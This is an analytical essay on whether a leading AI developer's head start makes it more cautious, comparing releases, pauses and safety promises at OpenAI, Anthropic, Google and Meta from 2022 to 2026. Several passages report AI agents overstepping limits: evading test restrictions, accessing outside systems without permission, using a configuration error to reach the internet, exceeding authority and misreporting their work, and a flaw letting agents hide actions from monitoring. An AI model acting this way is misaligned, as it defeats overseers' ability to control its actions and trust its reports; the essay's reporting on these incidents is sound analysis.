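In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including the weakened pledge and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei takes a milder position in his November essay, which describes a "race to the top" in which a company's good practices spread because recruits and customers prefer them. He says this works best for the leader but still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

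OpenAI's equivalent document is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 update, the company wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

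OpenAI's exception depends on what a rival releases, no matter how far behind that rival is. A compute cap that brought more companies up to the frontier would increase the chance that one of them carelessly releases a dangerous system, which could trigger the exception. But if the cap were low enough to prevent such systems, the exception would never apply.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

A lead can give a company a few months for caution at most, far less than the head of Anthropic has asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for safety work. No American company is a year ahead of the next one. Even the two-year lead over China that Anthropic hopes for would barely allow a two-year delay, and the United States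 would have to use all of it.

Amodei therefore wants companies to slow down together. His plan starts with independent evaluators working inside each company. Anthropic promised to accept them regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks coordinated pacing would give developers time without losing them commercial advantage, and the United States would keep its lead.

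In November he added that the law should block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Under that rule, a company whose rival was one week behind could pause to fix safety problems without being overtaken, because the rival would have to meet the same standard.

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the September proposal, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model gives a company time to test it before customers use it, but does little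 to address Amodei's main worry that AI inside the companies is speeding up the development of its own successors.

Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry also criticised the essay, which had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* describes an article in the state newspaper China Daily that called the proposal an attempt to blunt China's advance.

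China Daily had some basis for this. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Amodei's essay as urging democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Amodei wants export controls to slow China while American companies slow down too, so that they can take time for caution without shrinking America's lead. China has little reason to help with a slowdown designed to keep it behind.

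### Giving everyone time instead

A compute cap delays dangerous systems for every developer, so nobody needs a lead to benefit from the delay. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without a cap and 3-fold a year once the leader reaches the cap. A dangerous system that needs 15 times the leader's present effective compute would arrive after 12 months without a cap and about 30 months with a cap at the leader's present level.

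The cap therefore gives everyone about 18 more months. It also shortens the leader's margin by 3.6 months, half of which (1.8 months) the leader would have spent on testing and repair. On these numbers, the cap is better for safety if an ordinary month under it improves safety by more than about a tenth as much as a month of testing the finished system would.

A month under a cap could be worth much less, so this standard may be harder to meet than it sounds. Most of the developer's staff would still be trying to make models more capable. If they improved algorithms 5-fold a year instead of 3-fold, the delay would shrink to about eight months. The safety researchers would also be studying weaker models than the one that eventually matters. If safety research depends on having advanced AI to study, slowing AI down slows safety research too. *Against racing to AGI* presents this as one of the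 better arguments for racing, although the paper opposes racing overall.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. But he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a month of delay in 2026 is worth much more than a month in 2023 was, and a cap can be useful before the final system is built.

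### What it takes to get ahead

A company or country must gain a lead before using it to be cautious, and trying to gain one can speed up its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing as a game between two powers. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

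The paper argues that these payoffs understate the danger that racing creates for the winner. If this danger lowers the payoff from racing by 1.5, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Each side then prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. If it expects the other to race, it still prefers to race, since 0.5 is better than 0. A country that openly seeks a commanding lead gives its rival a reason to expect a race, and so to race itself.

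Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further and argues that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence to set an example, induces others to race as well. If its safety practices are inadequate, spreading them does little to make up for the lost time.

A very large lead might itself be dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. *Against racing to AGI* gives preventive war as one answer, since a country that expects a rival's AI to dominate it has a reason to attack before the AI is ready. A lead that gives a country plenty of time to test its system might therefore leave it much less time to prevent a war.

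### Whether the leader would spend it

The argument works only if the leader at some point stops putting speed first. *Against racing to AGI* defines racing as acting primarily to get AGI before others, an aim that gives a country or company a reason to avoid any rule or voluntary limit that would slow it down. A leader that raced to get ahead would have to reverse that policy just when its system was becoming most valuable.

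In the favourable scenario in the *2028* paper, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, "and the lead is growing". If the leading companies were stopping for long periods to test and repair their systems, one would normally expect the lead to shrink. It could still grow if export controls slowed China even more, but the paper describes faster economic growth and wider adoption of AI in that scenario and does not mention a pause.

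The leader also has to recognise when to stop. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain why he expects the company to find this out in time. Stopping once might not be enough either. *Against racing to AGI* notes that catastrophe remains possible at many stages, including long after the first AGI. A leader that used up its whole lead dealing with the first dangerous system would have no lead left when the next one came.

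Investors may limit the share too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus, filed before its stock went on sale in November 2026, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. The article also says that Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down, made in June, applied only if every rival did the same. Such a pledge wouldn't require a company to give up any of its lead, however long.

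## What leading AI developers have done with their leads

If a wide margin makes a developer more careful, the effect should be visible in the AI industry's history since 2022. The leading company's margin has ranged from a few weeks to most of a year, and about a dozen decisions to hold back a system or rush one out have become public. Companies differ in how much they care about safety regardless of their position, so the most useful comparisons are between the same company's conduct when it was ahead and when it was not.

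### Two chatbots that stayed in the laboratory

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had just trained the first Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei decided against releasing it and continued with internal safety testing. He didn't want to set off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. NDTV reports that Amodei later said on a podcast that the wait probably gained the world "a few months" and gave up the lead in consumer AI.

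Nobody outside Anthropic measured this lead. The three months are counted from the end of Anthropic's training to OpenAI's launch. This overstates Anthropic's lead, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a stronger model than the first Claude, in August 2022. Anthropic was ahead in having a chatbot it could have released, but perhaps not in anything else.

Anthropic's lead partly explains its decision to hold back Claude. Holding back could prevent a race only while no other company had released a similar product, and Amodei says Anthropic felt free to release its own once another company had. The decision therefore depended on Anthropic being first, however small its lead. Claude did not come out until March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, so part of the delay may have had more to do with building a product than with restraint.

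Anthropic kept a model private to avoid starting a race, but this may not have gained the world much time, and the model may even have helped to start one. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot.

Google may have had a longer head start. It demonstrated LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had refused to let researchers release it, saying it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google also had a search business and a reputation to protect. Outsiders couldn't test LaMDA properly, so the size of this lead is unknown too.

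ChatGPT changed Google's behaviour within weeks. According to the New York Times, managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, and the company said in a presentation the next month that it would "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it, and that the head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment by members of her team.

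Google's response to ChatGPT is the closest thing in the record to an experiment. The company and most of its technology stayed the same, but it became less cautious after a rival appeared. However, ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes, which would have made a release more attractive even if Google had still been well ahead.

### OpenAI's year at the top

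OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model. It said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer, and it brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. GPT-4 then led Epoch AI's index for 352 days.

With hindsight, OpenAI was about 19 months ahead when training ended, and it used about seven of those months, or a little over a third, before the release. (An earlier release might have helped rivals to catch up sooner, so the real lead may have been shorter.)

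The seven months before GPT-4's official release were less cautious than they sound. In February 2023, five weeks before that release, Microsoft put a version of the model into its Bing search engine, where it soon began threatening users.

OpenAI had also asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 would affect the race. According to the safety document published with the model, the forecasters predicted that the launch would accelerate the race less if OpenAI waited another six months. OpenAI did not wait, but if it had, and rivals had released their models when they actually did, GPT-4 would still have come out more than five months before any model that could beat it.

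When OpenAI released GPT-4, it was further ahead than it could have known. Anthropic released Claude the same day and Google opened Bard a week later, which made OpenAI's rivals look close. In Bostrom's example of the atomic bomb, the Allies also had a larger lead than they could tell.

OpenAI's use of its year in the lead is harder to interpret. In April 2023 Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, which may have reflected restraint or a shortage of chips and ideas. That November he told the Financial Times that work on it had begun.

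In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured so far, spread over four years. This was a smaller promise than it seemed, because it excluded any compute OpenAI secured later. If the company's compute tripled every year, the same amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

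OpenAI seems not to have kept even this promise. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received the promised compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

These events count against the argument that a cap would do harm by removing a lead. OpenAI had the widest measured lead of any company since 2022, and no one had overtaken OpenAI for most of the time the team existed. If OpenAI would not devote a fifth of its existing compute to safety even then, a cap that erased its lead would have had little such investment to reduce. But the answer depends on how safety investment is measured, because OpenAI spent a long time testing GPT-4 but gave longer-term safety research much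 less compute than it had promised.

### Shorter tests as rivals drew level

By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 had been the top model for a year when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Perrigo describes Claude 3 as, by some measures, the most capable model then available to the public. Anthropic had earlier held back a chatbot to avoid a race, but it was now leading one. Amodei justifies this by arguing that finding out how dangerous AI is requires building and studying powerful systems.

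OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, about ten weeks later, in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

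The closeness of the race explains OpenAI's conduct well in this case. OpenAI wanted to release before Google's conference, so it had to fit its tests into the time available.

The Financial Times reported a similar change on 11 April 2025. OpenAI had once given staff and outside groups months to test its latest models but was now giving them days, and some testers had less than a week with the forthcoming o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

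OpenAI was not ahead at the time, at least among released models. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March with 144.6 points, compared with 142.7 for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI puts the recent pace of progress at 14 points a year, so the gap was equal to about seven weeks of progress, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. OpenAI retook first place with o3 on 16 April, by 2.4 points, or about two months of progress.

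OpenAI spent more than six months on safety work when it was far ahead, and sometimes about a week when it was not. That is a much larger drop than the one-fifth cut in working time that Hill and Stein found among structural biologists.

Some of the fall in testing time has innocent explanations. OpenAI could reuse tests it had built for GPT-4, and GPT-4o was a smaller step than GPT-4. But even if better tools had made testing four times as fast, six months of work would still have taken six weeks. Some OpenAI staff also had longer with o3 than the outside testers did, since the company had announced the model in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it.

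Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI gained many customers and lost several of its best-known safety researchers. Either change could have shortened its tests even if its rivals had stayed a year behind.

### Four months with Mythos

Anthropic believed it had a real lead in early 2026. Its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released it only to selected organisations in April, as Mythos Preview, and two months later released a public version, Fable, with extra safeguards, according to UA.News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

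Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei counts the delay from February, making it four months long. He writes that it probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If the lead was six months, Anthropic gave up about two thirds of it.

The measurement of Anthropic's lead is Amodei's own, and public rankings didn't show that lead. Epoch AI's comparison in late May put OpenAI three points ahead of Anthropic, but it ranked only released models, and Anthropic was holding back its best one.

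The delay gave Anthropic's partners time to use Mythos to find and fix serious software vulnerabilities before attackers could use anything similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 such vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI infers the connection to Mythos from the timing, but it is hard to think of another cause for so large a jump.

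The lead partly explains this. Keeping a dangerous tool from attackers does little good if a rival already sells one, so a company months ahead has more reason to wait. The next company to reach a comparable level waited less. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it credits with a perfect score on a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that a limited set of organisations would get access that day and ordinary subscribers "over the coming days".

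But Fable was already public by then, and defenders had had the summer to fix their software, so a short wait in September may have been as reasonable as a long one in the spring.

Anthropic's restrictions have also outlasted whatever lead it had. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, Anthropic still limits Mythos to organisations it has vetted for work in cybersecurity or biomedicine, but this time it released the public version on the same day. Anthropic kept its filters and vetting when it had a close rival, even though such measures drive away some customers. It dropped the delay that could have lost it first place. Anthropic might say it no longer needed a delay because the safeguards already existed.

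Keeping a model from the public does not slow down the company that owns it. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its models now write 90% of the company's code. If Anthropic used Mythos to write code between February and June, it gave up sales by withholding the model, but its research still benefited.

### Pauses without a clear lead

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got around restrictions during tests and accessed outside computer systems without permission. Both companies stopped some of their work.

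Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic took similar steps. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside groups and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are the practice tasks in which a model learns by trial and error.

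Neither company had a clear lead. When OpenAI launched Astra three days later, it claimed that the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). But on 7 September Artificial Analysis, which ranks models by their combined test scores, listed both Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 53 points.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Two days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which topped the Artificial Analysis index with 58 points. OpenAI's most capable models were therefore idle while its main rival passed it on a prominent ranking. In the precipice model, a developer in that position has a strong incentive to hurry.

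OpenAI used its 11-day pause in frontier model training to have teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the company's software, and OpenAI repaired them. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training resumed on 1 October.

Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, too short to show up in any public measure of who is ahead. At 14 index points a year, even a complete halt of that length would set a developer back about one point, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model such as o3 is about three points wide.

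In late September, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that internal tests had found problems with the model's safety, alignment and handling of tasks without permission. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI explained that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

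OpenAI had just lost its place at the top of one index when it made this decision, so a lead can't explain it. The decision may have been partly commercial, because businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions.

The gap in OpenAI's releases was short. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk on OpenAI's own scale and was the company's first public system to reach the "high" level for speeding up AI development. OpenAI increased monitoring and tightened its filters, but still released the model to paying subscribers.

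By November the two companies were so close that which one led depended on who was judging. InfoCity gives Astra a lead of 5.5% over Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, and 1,318 points to 1,271 in a ranking of 3D modelling. By the usual formula for such rankings, a 47-point gap means that Astra would win about 57% of direct comparisons. But a few days earlier, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had introduced Mythos 5.2 as the most powerful model in the world, though most people can't use it.

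Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It had made the decision earlier, as Tech Trenches points out, because its 26 October prospectus already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The company said it wanted to improve its models' security and alignment. Its lead, if it had one, was at most a few months, which Amodei calls normal among American companies.

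Meta delayed a model even though it was not in the lead. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited safety and security as the reasons. In Epoch AI's May comparison, Meta's best model was 4.3 points behind OpenAI's, or about four months at the pace of progress then. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a motive to present it as proof that companies can restrain themselves.

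### Whether caution followed the size of the lead

The table lists the cases roughly from the widest lead to the narrowest.

| Case | Lead, and who measured it | What the developer did | Reason it gave | Does the lead explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4, 2022–23 | Almost a year after release (Epoch AI) | Released it seven months after training | Safety and alignment work | Partly |
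| OpenAI, superalignment team, 2023–24 | The same lead for most of the period | Promised 20% of its compute and reportedly never delivered it | None given | No |
| Google, LaMDA, 2021–23 | Unmeasured | Withheld it, then hurried out Bard | Safety and fairness standards | Partly |
| Anthropic, Mythos, 2026 | "Several-month" (Amodei) | Delayed public release by four months | Cybersecurity risk | Partly |
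| Anthropic, first Claude, 2022–23 | About three months, in chatbots only (Perrigo's account) | Held it for more than half a year | Fear of starting a race | Partly |
| OpenAI, two pauses, 2026 | None clear (Artificial Analysis) | Stopped some work for two weeks, then for 11 days | Incidents | No |
| Anthropic, training environments, 2026 | None clear (Artificial Analysis) | Paused the riskier ones for several weeks | Incidents | No |
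| Anthropic, next model, 2026 | A few months at most (Amodei) | Put off training by at least six weeks | Security and alignment | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o, 2024 | None; it had lost first place (Epoch AI) | Tested for about a week | Denied cutting corners | Yes, the lack of one |
| OpenAI, o3, 2025 | Seven weeks behind, then two months ahead (Epoch AI) | Gave some testers less than a week | More efficient tests | Perhaps |
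| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Behind on one index (Artificial Analysis) | Dropped the release; a successor followed in November | The model exceeded its authority | No |
| Meta, Muse, 2026 | About four months behind (Epoch AI) | Delayed a release | Safety and security | No |

Whether a company held something back did not depend on the size of its lead. Companies with no clear lead repeatedly held things back in 2026, and OpenAI failed to deliver its promised safety compute at a time when it was further ahead than any company has been since.

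The length of the delay followed the lead more closely. The three longest delays with known dates, each four months or more, came from companies that had some kind of lead or believed they had one. Companies that had no clear lead and gave a figure delayed by between 11 days and about six weeks. This may mean that incidents and dangerous capabilities determine whether a company delays, while its lead limits how long it can do so. If so, a cap that brought rivals level with the leader would put long delays at risk but not short ones.

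A dozen cases can't establish that a lead makes a company more cautious. Some of the pattern may come from the order in which companies reach new capabilities. The leader is the first to build a system that can, for example, break into computers on a large scale, so it must decide first what to do about it. It may therefore look more careful than its followers even if they would have done the same in its place. Anthropic's four months with Mythos and OpenAI's few days with Astra fit both explanations about equally well.

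Another problem is that the danger grew while the leads shrank. In 2023 no company had a model that could help much with developing its successor, but by late 2026 OpenAI was selling one. The growing danger would be expected to make companies more cautious even if closer competition made them less so, so the frequent pauses of 2026 don't show that close rivalry is harmless. They do count against the strongest version of the precipice model, in which evenly matched rivals take no precautions.

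The sources are also lopsided, because evidence of caution usually comes from the company itself and evidence of carelessness from unhappy employees talking to reporters. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the "most intelligent and aligned model" in the world, and reported that it went beyond its authorised target in none of the relevant tests, compared with 48% for an earlier model without its usual safeguards. Within a month, OpenAI had paused training over an escape and dropped Astra's successor for exceeding its authority. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

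Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The blogger thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes left it little choice.

The publicity a delay receives is a poor guide to its length. Tech Trenches observes that the four months with Mythos got a defensive post months later, while the six-week delay came with legislative proposals and headlines. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay was announced. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with safety, but investors evidently did not treat six weeks as a serious loss.

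Outsiders can't check the six weeks either, because they never saw Anthropic's original schedule. Tech Trenches still believes the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. OpenAI's second pause was opaque too, because the company didn't announce the restart until 23 October, 22 days after it happened.

Some restraint leaves no public trace. A company that is a year ahead can spend three extra months on testing without anyone noticing, because nobody is waiting for the model and no rival has released a similar one. OpenAI finished GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, and the public learned this only when OpenAI disclosed it. When rivals are a few weeks apart, customers and reporters notice a missed release at once. The record therefore probably understates how much caution wide leads have produced, although the same secrecy could equally hide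 a leader that tested nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit independent evaluators, who could settle the matter for future models by recording when each one finishes training and what the company does with it before release.
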